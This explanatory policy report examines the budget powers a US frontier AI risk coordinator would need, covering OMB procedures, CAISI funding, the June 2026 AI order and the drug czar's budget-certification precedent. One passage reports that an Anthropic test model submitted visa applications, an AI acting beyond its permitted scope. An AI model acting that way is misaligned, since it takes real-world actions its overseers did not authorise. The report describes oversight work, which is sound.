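# What authority a federal frontier AI risk coordinator needs over agency budgets

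## How agencies get their money and where a coordinator can step in

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and AI agents could act outside human control. Many US agencies share the work of responding, and the White House has repeatedly named a coordinator, an official who must align their work without running them. The latest is the Director of National Intelligence, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force the White House announced on October 4, 2026.

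A coordinator can call meetings and write strategies, but an agency's budget, which someone else controls, determines whether it can hire biologists or build a test facility. The Constitution gives Congress the power to spend. The president proposes a budget each year, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House staff office, assembles the proposal and later releases the money Congress grants. One year's budget takes about thirty months from first planning to the last day of spending.

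### The budget for fiscal year 2029

The federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so fiscal 2029 starts on October 1, 2028. Planning begins about eighteen months earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (2025).

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Spring 2027 | OMB sends agencies its planning guidance |
| Early September 2027 | Agencies send their requests to OMB |
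| Late November 2027 | OMB replies (the "passback"), and agencies may appeal |
| February 7, 2028 | Legal deadline for the president's budget |
| February to September 2028 | Congress works on appropriations, the laws that let agencies spend |
| October 1, 2028 | Fiscal 2029 begins; OMB apportions money once Congress has appropriated it |
| September 30, 2029 | Fiscal 2029 ends, and money granted for that year alone expires |

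The law sets the February deadline and the fiscal year. OMB sets the autumn dates, and the ones above are based on its *Summary of Requirements* (2025), which called for fiscal 2027 requests by September 8, 2025 and scheduled passback for around the end of November.

In practice, the budget process runs late. The fiscal 2027 budget was due on February 2, 2026, but OMB (2026) published it in April. President Trump signed the main fiscal 2026 spending law on February 3, 2026, four months into the fiscal year, as OMB Director Russell Vought told agency heads in *Reopening Departments and Agencies* (2026). Homeland Security did not get its funding until April 30, according to Vought's *Reopening the Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Agencies usually get through such gaps on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps existing programs going, and OMB instructs them to operate at a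 minimal level in the meantime. A new AI program in the fiscal 2029 budget could easily get no money until well into 2029, after a new president has taken office.

If agencies followed the usual schedule, they sent OMB their fiscal 2028 requests in September 2026, weeks before the White House announced the Super Intelligence Force. Fiscal 2029 is therefore the first budget its leader can shape from the beginning, and that money will arrive two years after the appointment at the earliest.

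### Before the request

OMB's spring guidance sets policy as well as deadlines. The fiscal 2019 guidance, for example, limited agencies' requests to what the previous budget had planned for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in Budget Development* (2025). Under a ceiling like that, an agency that wants a new AI testing team has to take the money from its other work.

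Each agency builds its budget request from the bottom up. Managers at each level make decisions, hear appeals and combine the results, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Executive Agencies in Budget Development* describes. Most internal disputes are settled by September, so an outsider who wants a program in the request does best to get involved in spring or early summer.

An established way to shape agencies' budget requests is a memorandum signed jointly by OMB and a White House adviser. Eloise Pasachoff's *The President's Budget as a Source of Agency Policy Control* (2016) describes one from July 2014 on biological threats. OMB's acting director and the president's homeland security adviser sent the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Agriculture, Commerce and others about five single-spaced pages of instructions on what to propose for fiscal 2016. A coordinator for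 frontier AI could do the same next summer without any new law, provided OMB's director agrees to sign.

According to its list of memoranda, OMB issued its fiscal 2027 research and development priorities on September 23, 2025, two weeks after agencies' budget requests were due. A memorandum that late can still guide OMB's own decisions, but an agency has to reopen a finished request to follow it.

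### Before OMB decides

An OMB program examiner, often a fairly junior civil servant, reads the request first, questions the agency and drafts a recommendation. The recommendation goes to a branch chief, then a division head, then a program associate director, who is a political appointee, and finally to a meeting with OMB's director. Few issues reach the director, and fewer reach the president. Pasachoff stresses that this leaves many decisions to lower-ranking staff, particularly on technical subjects that don't interest the political appointees.

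White House advisers have only an informal part in the budget process. National Security Council staff talk with OMB constantly, but whether they may attend the director's meeting has varied by administration. An adviser who wants to influence AI funding therefore needs to know which OMB examiner handles it and to reach that examiner before the autumn meetings.

In passback, OMB tells each agency what funding it has approved, and it can also give policy instructions. Programs the administration favors tend to get latitude in absorbing cuts, while less favored ones get detailed orders. An agency may appeal to the examiner, the director, a panel of officials or the president, depending on the rules OMB's director sets that year. An adviser can help at this stage, since an appeal backed by a White House policy council is more likely to succeed. But OMB tells agencies to start entering the passback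 figures without waiting for appeals, because appeals generally change very little of what they submit.

The president's budget is a proposal, and Congress may ignore it. A Republican Congress rejected most of the deep cuts that a Republican president sought for fiscal 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Trump's 2027 budget request doubles down on agency reorganizations panned by Congress* (2026). A line in the president's budget therefore doesn't guarantee funding, but an agency without one starts at a disadvantage.

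### After Congress has voted the money

The Antideficiency Act requires OMB to apportion appropriated money before an agency can spend it, so that agencies do not use up their money early and ask for more. OMB releases the money in portions, by period, by project or both, and reviews these releases at least four times a year. It can attach a footnote to a release that requires the agency to spend the sum on a particular activity, or to supply information before it gets the money. Officials who disregard a footnote risk suspension, dismissal, a fine of up to $5,000 or up to two years in prison.

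Apportionment is the fastest instrument in the cycle. A public record from OMB (2026) shows a fifth version of the year's apportionment for OMB's own account, dated February 18, 2026, less than three weeks after the previous one. An acting program associate director approved it. A coordinator with OMB's backing could have an apportionment hold back an agency's money for AI evaluations until the agency had agreed on a division of labor with neighboring agencies. The legal basis for such conditions is somewhat weak. The act orders OMB to apportion but doesn't mention extra conditions, and Pasachoff defends them by inference from the broader budget powers that Congress has given the president and OMB.

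Agencies can also move money after an appropriation is enacted. A transfer moves it from one appropriation account to another and must be authorized by law, while reprogramming moves it between purposes within one account and is usually less restricted. An agency needs OMB's approval before it can discuss either with the congressional committees concerned. Outsiders may never learn who gave that approval. When the Federal Air Marshal Service reprogrammed funds in fiscal 2003, OMB approved the change but declined to say whether its director or a lower-level official had been involved.

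For anything larger the president can send Congress a supplemental request in the middle of the year, and then everyone waits for a vote.

### Two legal limits

The first concerns purpose. Agencies may use an appropriation only for the purposes for which Congress made it, unless another law allows other uses. If Congress gives the Commerce Department money for weather satellites, neither the department's secretary nor a White House coordinator can spend it on testing AI models, however urgent the tests. Reprogramming helps only when the account's wording is broad enough to cover the new use. What a coordinator can do quickly therefore depends largely on how accounts are worded.

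The other limit is on withholding money. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 after President Nixon refused to spend money on programs he disliked. Under the act, a president who wants to cancel funds must ask Congress, and may withhold them for up to 45 days while it considers the request. If Congress does not pass a law canceling the funds, the agency must be free to spend them.

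The White House is now testing this rule. On September 25, 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, President Trump asked Congress to cancel $810 million in 11 accounts, and OMB changed the apportionments to hold the money back. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, calls this a pocket rescission. GAO's *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?* (2025) defines the term as a request made so close to the end of the fiscal year that the money expires before anyone can use it. Four days after Trump's request, GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concluded that the act permits only temporary withholding and that the president may not let the money lapse this way.

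The White House answers that the act does not expressly prohibit the practice. GAO's reading fits the text better, since a 45-day pause that always ends in cancellation would leave Congress nothing to decide. But the opinion will probably have no practical effect unless GAO sues, as Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) noted. When the administration canceled more than $4 billion in foreign aid by a similar maneuver in 2025, the Supreme Court let it go ahead. The justices found that the government had made a sufficient showing that the act did not allow the lawsuit, but said this was not a final ruling on the merits. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (*Washington University Law Review*, 2026) describes the wider problem that appropriations law is often exempt from judicial review.

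So the limit on withholding is weaker in practice than in law. This does little to help a coordinator who wants agencies to do more about frontier AI, because withholding money can only stop programs. It may even hurt, since money Congress has voted for AI testing could lapse in the same way.

### Why OMB outranks an adviser

A White House adviser has no more authority over agencies than the president has. Congress assigns most duties by law to a specific official, such as the Secretary of Commerce. The president can appoint and usually dismiss that official, but scholars disagree about how far the president may dictate the official's decisions. Supporters of the "unitary executive" theory hold that the Constitution gives the president all executive power. Their opponents hold that the president can bind lower officials only where a statute grants that power to the president by name.

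This dispute largely doesn't affect budgets. Statutes require the president to prepare the budget and let the president change what agencies request. A 1950 law lets the president delegate such tasks to agency heads and Senate-confirmed officials, such as OMB's director. An ordinary adviser is neither, and can only relay what the president wants. Agencies listen to an adviser as long as they believe the president does too. Advisers also lack the staff to check what agencies do afterwards.

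When Pasachoff wrote, OMB employed around 435 people. More than nine in ten were career civil servants, and almost half worked in the five Resource Management Offices that oversee agencies' budgets. OMB assigns examiners to each agency, who call throughout the year, question grant criteria and send back drafts. OMB also writes the president's management reforms into its budget instructions, so an agency has to adopt them to defend its budget request. It also controls what agencies may say. Once the budget is out, officials must support it before Congress even if they had just opposed it. In 2002 the head of the Army Corps of Engineers testified that the president's budget would lead to the loss of 45,000 jobs. OMB's director complained to the White House, which soon dismissed him.

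Pasachoff (2018) insists in *Controlling Agencies through the President's Budget Process* that the president's control over agencies through the budget process does not depend on Congress voting for what the president proposes. OMB reviews regulations as well as budgets. Russell Shay (2017), a conservation lobbyist, writes in *Comment on The President's Budget as a Source of Agency Policy Control* that the budget side controls what the government "actually does", while the regulatory side tries to control what people outside the government do.

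OMB has a weakness on frontier AI, though, because it is organized by agency and the subject spans several agencies. On the chart that Pasachoff reproduces, the examiners for Commerce, Homeland Security, energy and intelligence sit in four branches under three different political appointees, who stay for eighteen months on average. Each examiner can judge whether one agency's AI request is reasonable, but it takes someone whose job covers all of frontier AI to see that two agencies are paying for the same tests, or that nobody is paying for a necessary one.

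Congress and presidents have tried several ways to give coordinators power over agencies. A coordinator may certify budgets, which means formally finding an agency's request adequate or inadequate to the national strategy. A stronger power is to determine the budget outright, and another is to move money between agencies or accounts after Congress has granted it. Some coordinators approve the appointment of senior officials in other agencies. Others have been able to review draft regulations, or have held a lead role that requires agencies to work through them. Offices for drug control, intelligence, global AIDS and trade have held such powers, some by statute and some only at the president's direction.

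## Who handles frontier AI hazards in the federal government now

About ten departments and agencies handle some part of the frontier AI problem, and Congress funds each of them separately. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who now has to align them, already has the power to determine the budget of the National Intelligence Program, the larger part of US intelligence spending. The last column of the table shows that this power covers little of the work on frontier AI.

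| Agency | Work on frontier AI hazards | Does Clayton determine its budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce Department | Tests models that companies share voluntarily | No |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce Department | Controls exports of AI chips and, in June 2026, of Anthropic's models | No |
| National Security Agency (NSA), Pentagon | Decides which models are skilled enough at hacking to need review | In part |
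| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Homeland Security | Defends civilian federal networks and helps utilities, hospitals and banks defend theirs | No |
| Treasury Department | Leads a joint effort with NSA and CISA to find and fix software flaws | Only its intelligence office |
| Energy Department | Has the government's nuclear weapons experts, in its national laboratories | Only its intelligence office |
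| Health and Human Services | Funds biomedical research and responds to outbreaks | No |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Can sue companies that deceive consumers | No |
| Rest of the Pentagon | Buys AI for the military and is building a channel for AI companies to report incidents | Only its intelligence agencies, in part |

Of these, the export bureau and the FTC have the clearest legal power over AI companies. Most of the others depend on the companies' cooperation.

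### CAISI and the other testers

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick redirected it toward national security risks and foreign models, according to the think tank IFP. CAISI can't require companies to hand over their models, so it relies on agreements. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving it access to unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

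A model's performance depends on the software around it, so testers assessing a model try many setups to find out what it can do at its best. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, got there by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Some tests also require secret knowledge. To check whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers need people who know how to build one, and most of those people work for the Energy Department's laboratories. IFP expects CAISI to develop such tests jointly with Energy or Homeland Security.

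The Biden administration divided this work among agencies in the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM–25* (2024). The Commerce Department's institute dealt with the companies, the NSA tested for cyber capabilities, and the Energy Department tested for nuclear ones. President Trump replaced that memorandum in June 2026.

### The scramble of spring 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. IFP recounts that the government was largely unprepared. The White House hastily put together an interagency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after Anthropic released Mythos, CISA still had no access to it, even though its job includes helping power companies and hospitals defend themselves. CISA needed someone to decide which parts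 of the government got the model first, and more money probably wouldn't have solved that.

Trump was due to sign a draft executive order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had raised concerns. Trump signed a revised version in private on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable changes. The signed order lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other partners, down from 90 in the draft. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the drafters must consult, whereas the May draft included NIST's director without the Secretary. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the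 rest was much the same and that Sacks had only delayed the order.

### What the June order assigns

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* assigns the main role to Treasury, the Pentagon acting through NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA. They had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NSA's director makes the final decision on what qualifies. A developer can ask for a ruling on a model it is still building. It can then give the government the model for up to 30 days before other partners get it, and work with officials to choose who gets early access, so that companies running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses. Developers' participation is voluntary, and the order rules out reading any of this as a licensing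 requirement.

So NSA decides which models matter, but three departments share the design of the reviews, and CAISI's parent agency is only one of the offices they must consult. Others saw CAISI as the natural lead. IFP calls it the government's primary hub for understanding advanced AI. Two weeks after Trump signed the order, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presented NIST's request for money to expand CAISI so that it could lead US testing of commercial AI systems, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats.

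By October Commerce appeared to have won the lead role in practice. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the department managed the voluntary reviews and that top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had gone through them. Outsiders can't check how Commerce and NSA divide the work, because the White House hasn't published the framework. Officials reviewed a draft with several companies on August 4, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only companies that might take part would see the details. The White House finalized the framework that month but still hadn't published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access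 to it.

The rest of the order is about defense against hackers. Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue directives to civilian agencies on protecting their systems. These directives are legally binding, so CISA can make another department patch its software, although the department has to find the money. Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. OMB had 30 days to find out whether any existing grant programs had spare money for using AI to detect software flaws. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal hiring policy, had 60 days to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a recruiting program launched in December 2025. Defense One (2026) reported that the program had brought in ten people by late May.

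None of these new tasks came with funding. Agencies must carry out the order "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the order does not change the budget functions of OMB's director. Each task therefore competes for money with what an agency's existing accounts already pay for.

The order also leaves out biological weapons. Its tests measure only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen would not count as covered unless it was also good at hacking. The order does not name the Departments of Energy or Health and Human Services, which could take part only under a phrase about coordinating with other agencies "as appropriate".

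That same month Trump signed the memorandum that replaced Biden's. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), it covers the military and the intelligence agencies and mainly aims to speed up their use of AI while keeping the systems controllable. Under the memorandum, the intelligence director, the secretary of war and NSA's director must develop baseline security practices for AI (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The intelligence director therefore had duties on AI risk before October, but only within the national security agencies.

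### A letter from the Commerce Secretary

Commerce took the government's most forceful step that June. In the second week, Lutnick sent a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic, which led to the takedown of the company's Fable and Mythos models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Lutnick acted under existing export law and needed no new appropriation.

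Officials disagreed about who was in charge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doesn't oversee AI testing, yet Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to him. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the president's adviser on cybersecurity, thought Treasury had become too involved. Bessent and allies in the White House thought Cairncross had not shown enough urgency, Axios reported. Control over agency budgets wouldn't settle a dispute about who represents the government to AI companies.

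### What the work costs

Sources give at least three fiscal 2026 budget figures even for CAISI, the only body in the table that does little besides frontier AI. Congress allocated $10 million, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which asks the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee for more money. Gates and Szakal give $11.0 million. IFP gets about $15 million by counting part of a $10 million Technology Modernization Fund loan that CAISI is spending over two years.

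Each of these amounts is tiny next to the $11.132 billion that Congress gave the Commerce Department for the year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. CAISI gets about a thousandth of that total.

For fiscal 2027 the president requested $28.0 million, according to NIST. The increase is part of a request that would cut NIST's laboratory programs overall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so the other laboratory programs would lose about $130 million in total. The House committee's version would give the laboratories slightly less than the president requested, and would keep $175 million for a program that helps small manufacturers, which the president wanted to end.

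IFP has made the most detailed estimate of how much money CAISI needs. It based the estimate on the tasks that the administration's *AI Action Plan* and Lutnick had given CAISI, conversations with organizations that evaluate AI, and the cost of staff. A minimal center that runs basic tests would cost $26 million a year, close to what the president requested. A center that could do all the assigned tasks would cost up to $84 million. The largest item is $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, which would pay for about 70 technical staff at an assumed $350,000 each in salary and overhead. Continuous monitoring of new models would cost another $13.7 million.

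The estimate comes from an organization that wants a bigger CAISI. It assumes one salary for everyone and includes the cost of tasks that the action plan only recommends. But the president's request predates Mythos and GPT-5.5, so it is probably too low even for the administration's own purposes. IFP calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its national budget on testing AI as Britain does.

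A congressional discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 through 2029, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. The authorization would let Congress appropriate that much, but CAISI would still have to win its funds every year.

At a House committee session in July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to the same figure, $100 million, then withdrew it because it wasn't possible to know what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it, FedScoop reported. Members of both parties were willing to spend more but lacked a trusted estimate, which a coordinator with a few budget analysts could have provided.

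The president proposed cutting CISA's budget by about $491 million for fiscal 2026, while members of both parties preferred a cut of $134 million. For fiscal 2027, the budget's appendix shows another proposed cut of about $360 million. The main budget document gives a larger figure, and MeriTalk found the discrepancy unclear. Even the $360 million cut is more than thirty times CAISI's whole budget.

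The government publishes only totals for intelligence spending, so there is no public figure for NSA. Energy, Treasury, the FTC and Health and Human Services pay for their share of the work from accounts that Congress created for broader purposes. The June order requires the agencies to consult several officials, including the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. That office gets $8.0 million a year. It had 24 full-time positions in fiscal 2025, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

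### What counts as frontier AI risk spending

A coordinator would want a crosscut budget, a table that adds up what all these agencies spend on frontier AI hazards. Trump did not ask for one in the June order, where the nearest thing is OMB's search for spare grant money. The agencies would first have to agree on what to count, because the government spends money on using AI, researching it and guarding against it, and the same project often does more than one of these.

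It is hard to tell how much of NIST's AI budget goes to frontier hazards. Of the $55 million that Congress gave NIST for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, $10 million went to CAISI. Some of the remaining $45 million probably helps with frontier hazards, since methods for measuring AI reliability are useful for both weak and strong models. CAISI's work isn't all about risk either. NIST wants to expand it partly to speed up innovation and promote American AI abroad, and a strict count of spending on frontier hazards would exclude that part.

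The Pentagon's work is harder to classify because when its staff test a commercial model before putting it on a military network, they are both reducing the risk from a faulty model and deciding what to buy.

One workable rule would be to count a project only if its main purpose is to find, prevent or respond to a frontier AI hazard and the agency wouldn't run it if frontier models didn't exist. CAISI's tests for help with biological weapons would count, as would NSA's classified benchmarks and Treasury's clearinghouse. Military contracts for chatbots wouldn't count, and neither would the institute for AI in manufacturing that NIST expects to fund. CISA's routine work of getting agencies to patch their software also wouldn't count, because CISA did it long before these models existed.

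This rule undercounts. If AI lets criminals attack ten times as many hospitals, CISA's routine work is a large part of the response, and a total without it would mislead Congress. But including all of CISA would make the total useless, because spending on "frontier AI risk" would appear to drop by more than $300 million in the president's fiscal 2027 request, even though the request more than doubles the budget of the government's main testing center. Officials could instead count a share of each program, but the agencies would choose the shares, and an agency that expected a coordinator to protect AI money would claim that much of its work was about AI.

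Two totals would be better than one, with the first covering named projects that pass the strict rule and the second covering programs such as CISA's that frontier AI makes more urgent. NSA and the weapons laboratories would need a classified annex, so the public totals would always be incomplete.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The task force that Clayton leads grew out of an agreement with industry. In late September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The companies committed to stronger internal controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. Trump announced the task force days later.

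Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and to White House chief of staff Susie Wiles (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026). The vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks are also members (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). None of the four leaders comes from OMB or Commerce, which runs the model reviews.

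Curi describes a split among the members. One camp, which includes Bessent and Wiles, has quietly encouraged some oversight, while another around Sacks and Michael worries about slowing developers down. Trump wants the force to keep America ahead in AI as well as to protect Americans. It is also supposed to prevent overregulation, according to a newspaper report that AFP summarized in Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Kupor told Curi that AI regulation might end up divided among several agencies, which would give a coordinator more agencies to coordinate.

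The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and on what the federal government should be responsible for, is due 120 days later, about February 12, 2027. The members also agreed to commission a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. Biological risk, which the June order left out, is back on the agenda, though so far only as a subject for study.

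The White House said the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the accord. Michael will build the system AI companies will use to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and other problems. The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week, the force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification.

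Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at NSA, expects Clayton to let the six companies set up a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that writes standards for its own members. Clayton oversaw one for stockbrokers as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In Nguyen's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, the task force would offer voluntary guidance and judge whether the government needs legal powers as a backstop. Nguyen doubts that anyone would trust the companies to define safety alone, and wants a body such as the Energy Department's Sandia National Laboratories to help choose what to measure. His proposal would not give the task force a way to pay for that help.

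The force's most concrete product so far is a set of voluntary commitments with deadlines, which the six companies agreed to and the White House announced on December 3 (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

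The duties fall entirely on the companies, so the force has needed no power over any agency so far. Kupor and other officials argue that audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law, and that this can rival government oversight. That is a fair point about what companies tell investors, but securities law protects shareholders and would do little for a hospital that an AI agent had hacked.

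### What Clayton can direct

Trump did not say what powers the force would have when he announced it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The work Gold and Stan describe since the charter was adopted consists of reports, working groups and talks with companies, none of which requires power over budgets, staff or rules. A charter could not easily confer such power anyway. The president could give Clayton budget tasks under the 1950 delegation law because he is a Senate-confirmed agency head, but only through a written delegation published in the Federal Register. Adopting a charter at a task force meeting does not meet that requirement.

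In practice, the force's leaders act through the jobs they already hold. Ferguson can open an investigation, Michael can influence what the Pentagon buys, and Kupor can make it easier to hire specialists. Clayton can determine intelligence budgets, which for frontier AI mostly means part of NSA's. That power doesn't cover the civilian agencies' work on frontier AI, so Clayton can't move money to CAISI from the rest of NIST, reverse the cut to CISA, or have Health and Human Services hire biologists to study what models can do.

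The president's fiscal 2028 budget is legally due on February 1, 2027, eleven days before the force's report. If the White House submits it late, as it did in 2026, there may be time to make a few changes based on the report. Otherwise the recommendations will have to wait for the fiscal 2029 budget.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick controls most of the remedies available sooner. IFP estimates that about 70 percent of NIST's main research account is flexible, so NIST and Commerce could shift money to CAISI from other laboratory work. Commerce also has a fund for one-time expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. A coordinator could ask Lutnick to use either source.

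Clayton has one possible way to get intelligence money to CAISI, through the Economy Act, which lets one agency buy services from another. IFP suggests that agencies could use it to buy evaluations from CAISI. Clayton could put money for such purchases into NSA's budget, provided the tests served an intelligence purpose. IFP regards these purchases as a stopgap, too small to pay for even a minimal CAISI.

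## Certifying agency budgets: the drug control office

Jay Clayton can ask the Commerce Secretary for a bigger CAISI, but the secretary doesn't have to agree. The White House's drug policy director, often called the drug czar, has a formal way to press agencies on their budgets. Congress created the Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) in 1988 to plan the government's work against illegal drugs across dozens of agencies. Every year, in a process called budget certification, its director must tell agencies in writing whether they are asking for enough money to carry out the national drug strategy.

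The director has the rank of a cabinet secretary and needs Senate confirmation. Unlike Clayton, the director may not hold any other federal post.

### What the law requires

The procedure is in the U.S. Code's *Appointment and duties of Director and Deputy Directors*, which is section 1703 of title 21.

1. By July 1 the director sends department and agency heads recommendations for the next budget year and the four years after it, including specific initiatives to fund.
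2. Each agency gives the director a copy of its drug budget request when it sends the request to its own superiors, before OMB sees it.
3. The director replies in writing. If the request is too small, the reply must list the funding levels and initiatives that would make it adequate.
4. An agency that gets such a list "shall include" those items in its submission to OMB. It attaches an impact statement, which explains what the changes do to its other work and which later goes to Congress.
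5. When the agency submits its request to OMB, it sends the director a copy. The director checks whether the listed items are there, then tells the responsible committees of Congress that the budget is certified or "decertified".

An agency that ignores the list breaks the law, but the section sets no penalty. The director can only report the refusal to Congress. OMB may still accept the agency's lower figure, and the president may still propose it.

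Suppose a coordinator with this power had judged the president's $28 million request for CAISI too low and named IFP's figure of $84 million instead. Commerce would have had to ask OMB for $84 million and state what NIST's other laboratories would lose. OMB could have cut the figure back to $28 million, but Congress would have received the coordinator's number as well as the president's. The House committee lacked a trusted number when it discussed CAISI's budget in July.

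The director can find that an agency is asking for too little money, but the law provides no finding that an agency is asking for too much. Under the same rule, two agencies planning to run the same tests on the same AI models would both have their budgets certified.

The section also exempts the National Intelligence Program, unless the president designates it as part of the drug control effort or the drug and intelligence directors do so jointly. A frontier AI law copied from this one would leave out much of NSA's work unless Congress changed that clause.

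### One year's reviews

The best record of certification in practice is GAO's *ONDCP Efforts to Manage the National Drug Control Budget* (1999). It traces the fiscal 1999 budget from the first guidance to the final appropriations, focusing on ONDCP and four agencies: the Defense Department, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Customs Service, and the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), which funds drug treatment.

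ONDCP sent out instructions on format and deadlines in April 1997. In late June it gave cabinet officers a list of 30 initiatives to fund over five years. Over the summer, its analysts read the agencies' first drafts and asked whether each one fitted the strategy, covered the initiatives and included enough money for the agency's programs. ONDCP's internal memorandums describe the result as a collective opinion rather than a technical analysis.

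On August 8 ONDCP told departments by letter what their budget requests would need to be certified. Its director, Barry McCaffrey, then met cabinet officers or their deputies to discuss the letters. The letters mattered more than the formal certifications, most of which went out in late November, around the time OMB sent agencies its own decisions on November 25.

ONDCP issued 14 formal findings, which covered about 93 percent of the proposed drug budget. It certified ten departments and agencies that had submitted complete requests. It also certified three with incomplete requests, though it called one of these, the State Department's, only "minimally" adequate. It refused to certify the Defense Department's request.

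The process required most agencies to prepare a separate drug budget in ONDCP's format, and Customs needed two to three weeks to pick the drug items out of its ordinary request. This work would burden an agency as small as CAISI more than it burdened Customs.

### The Pentagon's $141 million

In his August letter McCaffrey told Defense Secretary William Cohen that the Pentagon's request had to include money for two programs, one against coca growing in the Andes and one against trafficking from Mexico. The Pentagon answered that it couldn't add anything yet, because Congress had not passed the defense laws for fiscal 1998. Its draft came to $809 million.

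On September 24 McCaffrey asked for another $141 million. He wanted $75 million for the Andes, $24 million for Mexico, $12 million for the Caribbean and $30 million for the National Guard's drug work. He met Cohen and Cohen's deputy, but they did not settle the matter. On November 6 he refused to certify the budget.

Cohen replied the same day that the sum was excessive. He wrote that the Pentagon already planned to spend $12 million in Mexico, would find it hard to spend more, and needed new authority from Congress for the Andean program. Defense officials also argued that the increase would squeeze other military programs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon’s Effort in Fight*. McCaffrey repeated his refusal the next day and wrote to senior officials and members of Congress. The press soon covered the dispute, including in Government Executive's *DoD, Drug Czar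 in Budget Spat* (1997).

The 1988 law required Cohen to comply before he sent his budget to OMB. That law had expired on September 30, five weeks before the refusal, and Congress was keeping the office open through an annual spending act.

McCaffrey appealed to OMB for the full $141 million. In mid-December the Pentagon announced it would support more money for drug control, and late that month it settled with OMB on $883 million. The agreement included about $75 million for three of McCaffrey's four programs. The Pentagon also promised to shift $15 million in expected savings to the National Guard program. The president requested the $883 million from Congress, which eventually provided $937 million, close to the $950 million McCaffrey had wanted.

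### Did the refusal move the money?

ONDCP's refusal to certify the budget did not secure the increase by itself. Cohen rejected the demand the day he received it, and the Pentagon announced its change of position more than a month later, while OMB and the president were settling the whole budget. According to GAO, the increase followed ONDCP's appeals to OMB and the president.

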